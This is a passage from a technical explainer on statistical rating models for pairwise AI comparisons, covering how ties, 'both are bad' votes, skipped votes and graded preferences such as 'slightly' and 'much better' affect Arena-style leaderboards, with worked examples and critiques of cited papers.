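They found that a single threshold predicted ties poorly. Some pairs tied much more often than their rating gap implied, and others much less. Giving each of the 3,455 pairs its own threshold would fix this but would mostly memorize the data, so Ameli and colleagues built the thresholds from a smaller set of numbers:

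η_AB = g_A · φ_B + g_B · φ_A

g_A is a short list of numbers fitted for model A, and φ_A is a list of the same length fixed in advance. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. With ten entries per list, called factors, the thresholds for all pairs depend on 1,290 fitted numbers. The fixed lists come from cosine waves and use no information about the models, so a factor doesn't represent a trait such as "writes short answers".

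Ameli and colleagues fitted these models to all the votes, and then to 90 percent of them to predict the other 10 percent. For Rao-Kupper, the typical errors in the number of ties per pair were:

| Tie thresholds | Error when fitted to all votes | Error on the held-out 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Ten factors | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Twenty factors | 16.8 | 66.4 |

The two columns are on different scales because the held-out set has fewer votes per pair. Ten factors cut the held-out error by half. Twenty factors fitted the known votes better still, but they overfitted and predicted new votes about as badly as a single threshold.

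Ameli and colleagues describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude. Their plots of each model's overall share of wins, losses and ties support an improvement of that size, but for individual pairs the error on ties fell about four- to sixfold. These errors give the most weight to pairs with many votes. On a measure that counts every pair equally, ten factors didn't improve Rao-Kupper's held-out predictions. For a single vote, the fitted model's typical probability for the actual outcome rose only from 36.4 to 36.6 percent.

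The rankings hardly changed across 30 variants, including Bradley-Terry with and without ties. The lowest Kendall correlation between two rankings was 0.96, which means they put about 98 percent of model pairs in the same order. The top models kept their places, and most of the differences came from another extension, which lets models' performances be correlated. Chen and colleagues likewise found a correlation of 0.999 between ratings that dropped ties and ratings that counted them as half-wins. How ties are treated matters little for the order of the models, but it does matter for the size of the gaps between them and for any claim about how often one model will beat another.

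### Do ties depend on the prompt or the models?

If people ask two models for the capital of France, both models will probably answer correctly and people will call it a tie, even if one model is far better. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that most ties are like this. They think a tie mainly reflects the query, so it shouldn't pull the two models' ratings together.

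They tested this on three public sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 comparisons of 55 text models, 24,000 of 13 search systems, and 30,000 of 17 models that can interpret images. Using Elo, Glicko-2, an online version of Bradley-Terry, and TrueSkill, they went through the votes in chronological order and predicted each result from the current ratings before updating them. Each method predicted a tie when the two models' chances were close enough, and otherwise a win or a loss.

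Then they repeated the test without updating the ratings after ties, though each method still had to predict them. In relative terms, accuracy rose by 3.0 percent for Elo, 1.1 percent for Bradley-Terry, 0.7 percent for Glicko-2 and 0.5 percent for TrueSkill. On the search data, Elo's accuracy went from 43.94 to 45.03 percent and TrueSkill's from 46.86 to 46.90 percent. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gains didn't come from using fewer votes.

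This is good evidence that treating a tie as half a win can make predictions slightly worse, but weaker evidence that ties carry no information about the models. Elo, Glicko-2 and Bradley-Terry don't model ties as a separate outcome, so the experiment tests both the ties and a rough way of handling them. TrueSkill does model ties, and it gained least from leaving them out, though Glicko-2 gained only slightly more.

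For a more direct test, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 queries from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on queries graded 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those graded 0 for subjectivity, which have a definite answer. If other queries tied 35 percent of the time, the easiest ones would tie about 48 percent of the time. Ties were less likely on the most subjective queries, and no other grade on either scale differed clearly from the average. Most queries are neither trivial nor purely factual, so these two properties leave most ties unexplained.

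Tang and colleagues also found almost no link between ties and the gap in ratings. Ties were less likely only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. They take this as a sign that ties don't indicate equal ability, but the older tie models predict a similar pattern. In the table of predicted ties above, a 100-point lead reduces the share of ties by a relative 3 to 7 percent, and a 200-point lead reduces it by 11 percent under Davidson and 25 percent under Rao-Kupper. Tang and colleagues report the gaps as percentiles, not points, so the results can't be compared exactly, but either tie model would predict a nearly constant tie rate among closely matched AI models.

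Tang and colleagues seem to have counted "both are bad" votes as ties. Between 30 and 40 percent of the votes in their data were ties, which is close to the 36 percent that Chen and colleagues get by adding ties and "both are bad" votes. If they did, their ties include very easy queries that both models answered well and very hard ones that both answered badly, and the total could hide a rise in the second group.

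These objections don't undermine their narrower conclusion that a single tie is weak evidence of which model is better, or by how much. But their broader claim that a tie depends on the prompt and not on the models is too strong. Ameli and colleagues' ten-factor thresholds predicted new ties better than a single threshold did, at least for pairs with many votes, so how often two models tie depends partly on the pair. One possible reason is that some models give very similar answers, which could produce many ties that don't indicate which model is stronger.

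A rating model can allow for both influences. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that takes a prompt and outputs a set of ratings specific to that prompt. One version uses the Rao-Kupper formulas and also outputs a cut-point for each prompt, so a simple factual question could have a wider band for ties than a request for a poem.

### "Both are bad" is a different kind of judgment

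A tie concerns the difference in quality between two answers, while "both are bad" concerns their level of quality. Chen and colleagues model the "both are bad" vote with a threshold r, the lowest quality a voter will accept. If even the better answer falls below r, the voter chooses "both are bad", so two terrible answers can get this vote even if they differ noticeably in quality.

The voting data fit this description. Among pairs of models whose versions never changed, voters rejected both answers in 20.4 percent of comparisons for the weakest third of pairs and 14.5 percent for the strongest third. The share was 14.7 percent on easy, single-turn English prompts and 17.2 percent on English prompts overall. A "both are bad" vote therefore carries information about the two models' combined quality, which a Bradley-Terry rating cannot represent.

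The share of "both are bad" votes also changes over time. For the same pair of unchanged models, it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues followed fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. It also rose when they tracked individual voters, though they identified voters by network address, so a "voter" was occasionally more than one person. Harder prompts and changes to the website didn't account for the trend. They attribute it to people becoming pickier as they got used to better AI.

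Ties showed no such trend, and the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed none in 2024. People rejected both answers more often, but when they chose one, they chose the stronger model as often as before.

On a leaderboard that counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, this change in standards narrows the gaps between ratings. If 64 percent of the votes on a pair of models are decisive and the stronger model wins two thirds of those, counting the rest as half-wins puts it about 75 points ahead. If pickier voters then choose "both are bad" more often, so that only 56 percent of votes are decisive, and the stronger model still wins two thirds of those, its lead falls to about 66 points, even though neither the models nor anyone's preference between them has changed.

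Dropping "both are bad" votes avoids this, at the cost of discarding the only absolute judgment in the data. Frick and colleagues keep it by adding an imaginary "bad" model with a rating of zero:

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + s_A + s_B)

P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + λs_B + 1)

The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped, λ serves as the tie cut-point, and the remaining probability is that of an ordinary tie. Two models of strength 1 would both be rejected a third of the time, and two of strength 10 about 5 percent of the time. This gives the ratings a real zero point, which ordinary Bradley-Terry ratings lack.

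Suppose 12 of the 30 ties in the running example had been "both are bad". The rating model would then place A 245 points above the imaginary bad model and B 204 points above it, so A would lead B by 41 points. These ratings depend on voters' standards, so a model rated 245 in 2023 could have a lower rating a year later because people had come to expect more.

Chen and colleagues suggest asking in every comparison both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. This would record the preference even when both answers are poor. To correct for changing standards, they recommend keeping some unchanged models in the arena as a reference. They used other models' pairs to estimate the monthly change, and subtracting it reduced the average upward trend for 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

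### Skipped votes

A skipped vote shouldn't count as a tie, because the person gave no judgment. They may have seen no difference, disliked both answers, or wanted to get on with the conversation. Leaving skips out still affects the ratings if some of those people would have called a tie when asked.

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10 percent of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. It started counting votes from these comparisons on its leaderboards on May 12. Arena leaves out the comparisons that users skip, so every vote from a converted chat is for one model or the other, with no ties.

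Arena's ratings now combine votes with ties and votes without them. In the running example, counting ties as half-wins puts A 35 points ahead in ordinary comparisons. Suppose a second group of 100 people with the same opinions compared A and B in converted chats, and the 30 who saw no difference all skipped. Adding this group's 40 wins and 30 losses gives A a score of 95 out of 170 and raises its lead to 41 points, even though the two groups have the same opinions. The real effect depends on why people skip and on how many votes come from converted chats. Two models that met mostly in converted chats could look further apart than two models with the same difference in strength that met mostly in ordinary ones.

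## Models for graded judgments

The methods so far treat every win alike. In the running example, they count the 15 people who found A much better the same as the 25 who found it slightly better. A rating model can use this difference without assuming that "much better" is worth, say, twice as much as "slightly better". Tutz (1986) extended the Bradley-Terry model to graded preferences in *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response*. Agresti (1992) presented the two versions described first below, the cumulative model and the adjacent-category model, in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*.

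### The cumulative model

The cumulative model adds a second cut-point to the Rao-Kupper model. As before, d is A's lead in log-odds. A voter names a winner if the felt difference is larger than the first cut-point, η₁, and says "much better" if it is also larger than the second, η₂:

P(A wins by any margin) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − η₁)))

P(A is much better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − η₂)))

The probability of "A slightly better" is the first of these minus the second. The formulas for B replace d with −d. A seven-point scale needs a third cut-point.

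Each cut-point gives its own estimate of A's lead. In the running example, 15 percent of voters found A much better, which is log-odds of −1.735, and 10 percent found B much better, which is −2.197. Half the difference is 0.231, or 40 rating points. The same calculation for wins of any margin gives the 38 points of the Rao-Kupper model:

| Margin | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's implied lead | Cut-point |
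|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least "slightly better" | 40 | 30 | 38 points | 109 points |
| "Much better" | 15 | 10 | 40 points | 342 points |

The margins are therefore consistent with the wins. The cumulative model fits a single lead to both rows. The maximum likelihood estimate of that lead is 39 points, which reproduces all five vote counts to within half a vote. The unit is still log-odds, so a 39-point lead means that A would win about 56 percent of votes if ties were not allowed. Merging "slightly" and "much" turns the model back into Rao-Kupper without changing the meaning of d, so ratings from three-point and five-point scales estimate the same quantity.

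How much more a strong vote counts than a slight one depends on how often people use each label, so the analyst never has to choose the weights. A vote's pull on a rating is the rate at which its log-likelihood changes as the rating rises. Suppose two models are level and, as in the running example's averages, 12.5 percent of votes on each side are "much better" and 22.5 percent are "slightly better". A strong vote then has a pull of 0.875 and a slight vote 0.525, so the strong vote counts 1.67 times as much. If only 2.5 percent of votes on each side were strong and 32.5 percent were slight, the ratio would be 1.56.

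The two rows of the table can also disagree. Suppose A's 40 wins consisted of 5 strong votes and 35 slight ones, and B's 30 wins of 20 strong votes and 10 slight ones. B would have 15 more strong votes than A, and A would have 25 more slight votes than B. These differences cancel when a strong vote counts 1.67 times as much as a slight one, so the cumulative model would rate A and B equal. But it would fit badly, predicting 12.5 strong votes for each side instead of 5 and 20. Wins of any margin would still put A ahead by 38 points, while strong wins alone would put B ahead by 135, and no single lead can describe both results.

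Moreland and Superdock (2018), in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill*, avoid this compromise by rating teams separately at each margin. They redefine a win as winning by more than n points, run Elo for every n, and combine the results to predict the full range of scores in American football. In the altered example, this method would rank A first on a leaderboard of wins and B first on a leaderboard of strong wins. However, large margins are rare, and Moreland and Superdock warn that their ratings for lopsided games rest on too few results to be reliable.

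### Labels are not evenly spaced

In the 1958 experiment, 30 secretaries compared typewriter ribbons on a seven-point scale, although the early papers on ties needed only three of its levels. Each secretary compared all ten pairs of five brands, giving 300 judgments. They chose "moderate" 135 times, "strong" 70, "mild" 52, and no preference 43.

Agresti fitted the cumulative model to these judgments and got cut-points of 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40 in log-odds, or about 64, 144 and 417 rating points. A perceived difference had to grow by 80 points to get from the start of "mild" to the start of "moderate", and by another 273 to reach "strong". Coding the labels 1, 2 and 3 would have treated these two steps as equal.

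The cut-points describe an average voter, but people use scales differently, and some rarely say "much better" about anything. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews versions in which cut-points vary with voters' characteristics or vary randomly from person to person. These versions work best when each person judges many pairs. Chatbot Arena's early users averaged fewer than three votes each, which is too few to learn how an individual uses a scale. Cut-points can also depend on the items compared. Ameli and colleagues fitted ten-factor tie thresholds to Arena votes, which let the threshold for a tie vary with the AI models being compared. A pair of AI models that often ties may also have an unusual share of strong votes.

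Treating repeated judgments by the same person as independent can also distort the results. Agresti had 53 students compare Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi in pairs on a five-point scale, and fitted the adjacent-category model to their judgments. Treating all the judgments as independent gave fairly good evidence that the drinks differed, with a test statistic of 7.79 against the usual threshold of 5.99. Allowing for each student's three judgments to be related reduced the statistic to 3.41. It also shrank the estimated gap between Coke and Classic Coke by about 30 percent, so dependence affected the ratings as well as their uncertainty.

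### The adjacent-category model

The adjacent-category model compares each answer on the scale with the next one up. If θ is the difference between the two models' ratings, then

ln [P(next answer up) / P(this answer)] = a constant for that step + θ

The constants account for voters choosing some labels more often than others. They are symmetric, so they cancel out when A's votes are compared with B's at the same strength. "A slightly better" is two steps above "B slightly better", so the odds between them are e^(2θ). "A much better" is four steps above "B much better", so those odds are e^(4θ), the square of the odds for slight votes. In the running example, the slight votes split 25 to 20, or 1.25 to 1. The square of 1.25 is 1.56, close to the strong votes' odds of 15 to 10, or 1.5 to 1.

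On a seven-point scale, the odds for the strongest votes are the cube of those for the mildest. For Agresti's ribbons, the estimated odds favoring the best over the worst were 3.4 to 1 among mild preferences, 11.5 to 1 among moderate ones, and 38.9 to 1 among strong ones. These odds are easier to explain than the cumulative model's because each applies to a single label, rather than to a label and everything stronger. With two levels, the model is Bradley-Terry, and with three it is Davidson's model of ties.

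With equal steps, a strong vote on a five-point scale again counts exactly twice as much as a slight one, which is the assumption this section is meant to avoid. Agresti's more general version estimates a score for each label instead. In the running example, if "slightly better" has a score of 1, "much better" has a score of ln(1.5) / ln(1.25), or 1.82. For the ribbons, with "strong" fixed at 3, the estimated scores for "mild" and "moderate" were 1.93 and 2.32, rather than the 1 and 2 that equal steps would give.

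The 300 ribbon judgments are too few to show which scores are right or whether the cumulative model is better. Agresti measured misfit with a statistic that should be close to its degrees of freedom if a model is correct. It was 48.2 on 53 degrees of freedom with equal steps, 45.6 on 51 with estimated scores, and 49.8 on 53 for the cumulative model. Estimating the scores adds two parameters, which could easily produce that much improvement over equal steps by chance. All three fits put the five ribbons in the same order.

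### G-Elo

Szczecinski (2022), in *G-Elo*, turned the adjacent-category model into an update rule for sports, where the margin is a number of goals or points. G-Elo first sorts margins into a few levels, such as a narrow loss, a draw and a wide win, then applies

new rating = old rating + K × (score for the result − expected score)

This update rule has the same form as Elo's, but a result can have scores other than 0, ½ and 1, and the expected score is the average over all levels, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. As with Elo, each update is a gradient step on the likelihood. The cumulative model doesn't lead to such a simple rule.

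With English Premier League results graded into seven levels, a draw scored 0.5, a win by one goal 0.73, a win by two 0.85 and a win by three or more 1. The second goal therefore added about half as much as the first. Szczecinski derived these scores from home advantage. Home teams won more often than away teams at every margin, and the ratio of home to away wins, which was larger for wide wins, shows how strongly each level responds to a team's advantage. Arenas can't easily use this method because the formula divides by the advantage of one side, and neither side should have much of an advantage when a website randomly assigns the two answers to left and right. Maximum likelihood can estimate the scores instead.

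The derivation also shows that ordinary Elo makes an assumption about how often draws occur. Counting a draw as half a win is equivalent to using a three-level model in which equal opponents draw half the time, with the rating scale adjusted to match. Few sports and few of the AI arenas described earlier have that many draws.

Szczecinski set the parameters on five seasons of each sport and tested them on the second halves of the next five. Moving from three levels to seven had these effects on predictions of a win, draw or loss:

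| | Football, 3 levels | Football, 7 levels | NFL, 3 levels | NFL, 7 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.974 | 0.968 | 0.630 | 0.622 |
| Correct predictions | 54.4% | 53.9% | 63.8% | 66.6% |

The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(probability given to the actual result). Its improvement means that the typical probability rose from 37.8 to 38.0 percent in football and from 53.2 to 53.7 percent in the NFL, the top American football league. With margins, the ratings correctly predicted 5 fewer of the 950 football games and 18 more of the 640 NFL games. Most of the predictive value was already in the wins. Predicting every football game from the overall shares of home wins, draws and away wins gave a logarithmic score of 1.054. Three-level ratings lowered that score by 0.080, and the extra levels lowered it by only another 0.006.

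Szczecinski argues that such small gains matter because a slight edge over a bookmaker can be profitable. But a referee counts goals, while "much better" is one person's impression, so the results don't show how much AI leaderboards would gain.

### The generalized Bradley-Terry family

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, put many of these models into one family. Let t_A and t_B be the ratings, and let θ = t_A − t_B. The probability of a signed margin r is

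P(r) = f(r) e^(rθ) / (the sum of f(s) e^(sθ) over every possible margin s)

The function f is the distribution of judgments between two equally good items, and it is symmetric because neither side should be favored. If A is better, the factor e^(rθ) makes positive margins more likely and negative ones less likely, with the largest effect on the largest margins. The model is the Bradley-Terry model when f allows only +1 and −1, and the adjacent-category model with equal steps when f allows several evenly spaced margins.

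The family has a property that makes it easy to see what the ratings depend on. The logarithm of P(r) is ln f(r) + rθ − Φ(θ), where Φ(θ) is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Adding this up over all votes gives three parts:

- The sum of ln f(r) doesn't contain the ratings, so it can't affect which ratings fit best if f is fixed.
- The sum of Φ(θ) depends on who met whom and how often, but not on how anyone voted.
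- The sum of r(t_A − t_B) is each model's rating multiplied by the sum of its signed margins, added up over all models.

Only the last part contains both the votes and the ratings. Once f and the schedule of comparisons are known, the ratings therefore depend on the votes only through each model's total signed margin. In the running example, that total is +15 for A and −15 for B. At the best ratings, without a prior,

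A's total signed margin = sum of A's expected margins over all its votes

This is the score equation from the Bradley-Terry model, with margins in place of wins.

Two slight wins therefore add as much to the total as one strong win, even if they came against different opponents. In the altered example above, where B won less often but more emphatically, the totals are −5 for A and +5 for B. This model therefore rates B higher, whereas the cumulative model rated A and B equally. Totals also can't reveal a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margins, all three totals are zero. Fang and colleagues show that the ordered models described here share this limit. If A at least breaks even with B, and B with C, these models require A to do at least as well against C as A does against B and as B does against C.

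### Fitting the running example

An analyst can choose f in advance or estimate it from the votes. Leaving the symmetric frequencies of the five judgments free gives θ = 0.105 when the margins are coded from −2 to +2. Another option is to assume that two equal models would receive all five judgments equally often. The two choices predict very different votes:

| Judgment | Actual votes | Predicted, frequencies free | Predicted, frequencies equal |
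|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 15 | 15.1 | 23.1 |
| A slightly better | 25 | 24.8 | 21.4 |
| Tie | 30 | 30.0 | 19.9 |
| B slightly better | 20 | 20.2 | 18.4 |
| B much better | 10 | 9.9 | 17.1 |

Both fits necessarily match the total margin of 15, but only the first describes how people used the scale. It predicts both the slight and the strong votes well with a single θ, so counting a strong vote as two slight ones is a reasonable approximation here.

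The first fit estimates f from the number of votes at each strength as well as the total margins. With two models, ties then have no effect on θ, as in Davidson's model. If the frequencies are instead fixed in advance to be equal, every tie pulls the ratings closer together.

### Converting to rating points

Multiplying θ by 173.7 would wrongly give A a lead of 18 points, because that conversion is for log-odds and θ isn't the log-odds of winning. Even with only two possible judgments, +1 and −1, the odds of a win are e^θ to e^(−θ), so the log-odds are 2θ. Fageot and colleagues equate this case with the usual Bradley-Terry formula, in which the log-odds equal the rating difference, so a user who follows their notation could be out by a factor of two.

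With five judgments there are several possible conversions, depending on what the points should predict:

| Votes that the lead should describe | Predicted log-odds | Lead | Lead from the raw votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" only | 0.418 | 73 points | 70 points |
| All decisive votes | 0.283 | 49 points | 50 points |
| "Slightly better" only | 0.209 | 36 points | 39 points |
| All votes, with ties as half-wins | 0.198 | 34 points | 35 points |

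A leaderboard should compute the predicted chance of a win, apply its usual rule for ties, and convert that chance into points. The result is comparable with an ordinary rating that uses the same tie rule.

With the fitted f, one unit of θ corresponds to about 470 points for decisive votes, and this barely changes as the gap grows. The figure depends on how often voters say "much better", and ranges from 347 points if they never do to 695 if every decisive vote is that strong. Recording the same votes as ±1 and ±0.5 instead of ±2 and ±1 doubles θ to 0.209 without changing any prediction, so a published θ is hard to interpret without the coding and f.

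### What the family guarantees

Fageot and colleagues prove three properties of these models, each with conditions that matter for a leaderboard.

The best ratings exist and are unique if the statistical model includes a Gaussian prior, which makes ratings far from zero less plausible. Without the prior, an AI model that has won every vote by the largest possible margin still gets an infinite rating. But if a new AI model has won 12 votes against one opponent, all by "slightly better", and f is fixed on a five-point scale, its rating is finite even without a prior because its average margin is below the maximum, whereas the Bradley-Terry model would make it infinite.

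Strengthening an existing vote for A, for example from "slightly better" to "much better", also raises A's rating. The original proof of this property allows only one comparison per pair, but *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) extends it to repeated comparisons, which every arena has.

Adding a new win, by contrast, raises A's rating only if its margin is larger than the model predicts, so only a win by the largest possible margin is certain to raise it. With f fixed at the values fitted above, A's expected margin passes +1 once its lead reaches about 370 points in decisive votes. Beyond that lead, another vote of "A slightly better" (+1) lowers A's rating. Under plain Bradley-Terry, a win can never lower the winner's rating.

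The guarantee also requires f to be fixed in advance. It can fail if the fit estimates f from the same votes. In a two-model example with frequencies like those above, once A leads by a little over 200 points, changing one vote for A from "slightly better" to "much better" slightly lowers A's rating. At that lead, almost all strong votes should go to A, so the changed vote is mainly evidence that strong votes are common.

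A vote for an item can also lower that item's score when a formula computes scores from features instead of giving each item its own rating. The 2025 paper gives a simple example. Suppose an item's score is a weight times one feature, and the feature is 1 for the first item and 2 for the second. A vote for the first item reduces the weight, which lowers the first item's score and lowers the second's by twice as much. The paper proves that some features don't cause this problem, including group labels such as the channel that published a video.

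Finally, a single vote can change the ratings by only a limited amount, which protects against slips of the mouse and, to some extent, against sabotage. This limit exists only if the model has a prior and the scale has a largest margin. It grows in proportion to the variance of the prior, so a weak prior guarantees little protection. With margins from −1 to 1 and a prior variance of 50, the limit is 283 rating units, while a gap of only 10 units implies an average margin of 90 percent of the maximum under the slider model below. One vote would usually change the ratings by far less than the limit.

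### Slider judgments

On Tournesol, a website where people compare YouTube videos, contributors use a slider that runs from −10 to 10 to show which of two videos they would recommend more widely. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes how the website turns the slider positions into scores. The website uses the generalized Bradley-Terry family with a uniform f, which assumes that every position is equally likely when two videos are equally good. The prior has the variance of 50 used above.

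With margins rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the expected margin is

expected margin = (e^θ + e^(−θ)) / (e^θ − e^(−θ)) − 1/θ

For small gaps this is about θ/3. A uniform f also makes the conversion to rating points simple, because the chance that the slider lands on A's side is exactly 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), which makes θ the log-odds that A wins. If the hundred votes in the running example were slider positions with the same average margin, 7.5 percent of the maximum, θ would be 0.226 and A's lead would be 39 points.

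In the uniform model, a judgment at the exact center of the slider still affects the ratings. It adds nothing to either item's total, but it adds another comparison that the stronger item should have won by some margin. If the running example had 100 ties instead of 30, A's lead would shrink from 39 points to 23. *Tournesol* (2021), an earlier account of the website, used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with the slider position inserted, and noted that a position of zero was then equivalent to not voting.

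The uniform assumption is hard to defend for AI answers because it implies that people comparing two equally good answers drag the slider to an extreme as often as they leave it near the center. The five-point fit with equal frequencies made the same kind of assumption, and it predicted too many strong votes and too few ties. It also put A's lead in decisive votes at 39 points, when the actual lead was 50. Fageot and colleagues do not settle how much ratings generally depend on the choice of f.

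Fageot and colleagues also simulated judgments of 500 items from the uniform model and rounded them to different numbers of levels. As the number of levels rose, the error in the ratings fell toward the error with unrounded judgments. Tournesol chose 21 positions to gain precision without giving people too many choices. The simulated judges followed the model perfectly, so the experiment can't show whether real people use 21 positions consistently.

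Because people use sliders differently, Tournesol fits each contributor's scores separately, then puts them on a common scale before combining them. To set the scale, it compares how different people scored the same videos, using up to 100 of its most active trusted contributors as the reference. An arena whose visitors vote only two or three times could not use this method because it would have too few judgments from each person.

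### Least squares on margins

If f is a normal distribution, the generalized Bradley-Terry model becomes ordinary least squares. Let m_A and m_B be ratings in the same units as the margins. The best ratings then minimize

sum over all votes of (r − (m_A − m_B))²

so each rating gap is as close as possible to the average margin between the two models. In the running example, A leads B by 0.15 on the scale from −2 to 2, which is just the mean signed margin. Henry Scheffé proposed a least-squares method for graded comparisons in 1952. Agresti notes that, for the same label scores, it ranks items in the same order as the adjacent-category model, at least when every pair is compared equally often.

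With more models, least squares is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose three models meet equally often, and the average margins are 0.15 for A over B, 0.30 for B over C, and 0.30 for A over C. Add up each model's average margins and divide by the number of models:

| Model | Sum of average margins | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 | 0.15 |
| B | −0.15 + 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C | −0.30 − 0.30 = −0.60 | −0.20 |

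A's lead over B falls from 0.15 to 0.10, because A did no better than B against C. When some pairs of models are compared more often than others, the calculation requires solving a set of linear equations, but it still avoids the iterative search that maximum likelihood usually involves.

This simplicity comes from assuming that margins have no upper limit. A single vote with a large enough margin could then move the ratings by any amount, as Fageot and colleagues prove for the normal model. A bounded scale, such as a slider that stops at 100, mostly removes this danger but creates another. Suppose A beats B by an average of 1.5 on the five-point scale, and B beats C by 1.5. Least squares predicts that A will beat C by 3, but no vote can exceed 2. If the three pairs have equally many votes and every voter gives A the maximum against C, adding those votes lowers A's estimated lead over B from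 1.5 to 1.17.

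## Weighting strong votes and averaging margins

Many evaluators of AI models collect graded judgments but don't fit a graded model to them. They merge the grades into wins and losses, average the margins, or give strong votes extra weight in an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

### Merging the grades

For *Command A* (2025), the technical report on its model of that name, Cohere showed annotators a prompt and two answers. The annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, could mark common failures, and then chose from the same five options as in the running example. Cohere counted slight and strong wins equally, counted ties as half-wins, and reported each model's win rate against the same competitor. With this scoring, A's win rate in the running example is 55 percent.

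Cohere found that a win rate using all five points ranked the models in the same order as one that merged the grades of preference. It still kept the five options because they helped annotators feel confident in their judgments. The unchanged order is not surprising, because merging the grades can change it only if one model wins more often and another wins by larger margins.

### Net win rate and Good-Same-Bad

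Search engine researchers often label comparisons Good, Same or Bad, a method they call GSB. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) uses it to compare a search system's answers with a baseline's, and reports the net win rate (Good minus Bad, as a share of all judgments) as "net gain". *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (2025) calls the same figure ΔGSB. In that paper, "Same" covers two equally good results as well as two equally bad ones.

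In the running example, A's net win rate of +10 points and its win rate of 55 percent are the same result on different scales. Both correspond to the 35-point rating lead from counting ties as half-wins. Neither number shows how common ties were, since a model with 10 wins, 90 ties and no losses would also have a net win rate of +10 points.

### Average margins

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gets signed margins from an AI judge, which grades both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality and fluency. The margin is the average difference in grades across the six criteria and both orders of presentation. All six criteria count equally, so an answer that is five points worse on factuality and one point better on each of the other five gets a margin of zero.

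*From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark of 500 difficult prompts. An AI judge compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, in both orders, and picks one of five labels from "A >> B" to "B >> A" each time. A Bradley-Terry fit then gives each model a win rate against GPT-4-0314. Li and colleagues wanted big losses to lower a model's score more than small ones. A Bradley-Terry fit does this only if strong verdicts get extra weight, but they don't give the weight in their announcement.

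Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page averages the labels instead. Its scores for individual prompts run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125, which is consistent with valuing the five labels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and averaging the two orders. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.685 on this page, while its win rate on the original leaderboard was 82.6 percent. Treated as win rates, these figures correspond to leads of 135 and 271 rating points over the same baseline. The coding could explain much of the difference, because it counts a slight win as three quarters of a win, though the underlying verdicts may not be identical. In the running example, this coding gives A an average of 0.5375, or a lead of 26 points instead of 35.

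Fractions make more sense when the judge produces them than when a researcher assigns them, for example by scoring "slightly better" as 0.75. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used an AI judge whose preferences are numbers between 0 and 1, and tried three ways of entering them in a Bradley-Terry fit. The first counted anything above 0.5 as a win, the second treated values from 0.475 to 0.525 as ties, and the third kept the fractions, which gave the most accurate rankings.

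### Averages depend on the opponents

A net win rate or mean margin describes a model's record against the opponents it happened to meet, without adjusting for their strength. Suppose model P is rated 50 points above model Q, and there are no ties. If P meets only models rated 100 points above it, it wins 36 percent of its votes and has a net win rate of −28 points. If Q meets only models rated 100 points below it, it wins 64 percent and has a net win rate of +28 points, so it appears far better than P despite being worse. Mean margins have the same problem.

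In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two AI-built versions of a browser game and vote for the better one. The paper reports each AI system's raw share of wins and an adjusted figure, which it calculates by fitting Bradley-Terry ratings and averaging the system's predicted chances of beating each of the others. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) similarly scores each of 28 models by the expected number of points it would earn from meeting every other model once. A win earns 1 point and a tie earns half a point, so the maximum score is 27 and the average is 13.5.

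These scores are as easy to read as a win rate, and they adjust for which opponents a model faced. But they still depend on which models are on the list. Adding a weak model to *3D GameDev Arena* would raise every stronger model's average predicted chance of winning.

Cohere's fixed competitor also gives every model the same opposition, but the choice of competitor affects the gap between the models' win rates. Suppose two models are rated 100 points apart. They would win 50 and 64 percent of the time against a competitor rated level with the weaker model, but 91 and 95 percent against a competitor rated 400 points lower.

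### Counting a strong vote several times

A Bradley-Terry fit can use the strength of each vote as a weight, w:

weighted log-likelihood = sum over all votes of w × ln P(winner beats loser)

A vote with a weight of 3 affects the ratings exactly as three identical votes would. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) used weights of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" to train a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score individual answers. They compare this to sampling the stronger preferences repeatedly. The weights raised the reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 91.5 to 92.7. This suggests that the strength labels contain useful information about answers, but it doesn't show that the same weights improve a leaderboard.

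In the running example, with ties dropped, the weights have this effect:

| Weight of a strong vote | A's weighted wins | B's weighted wins | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 50 points |
| 2 | 55 | 40 | 55 points |
| 3 | 70 | 50 | 58 points |
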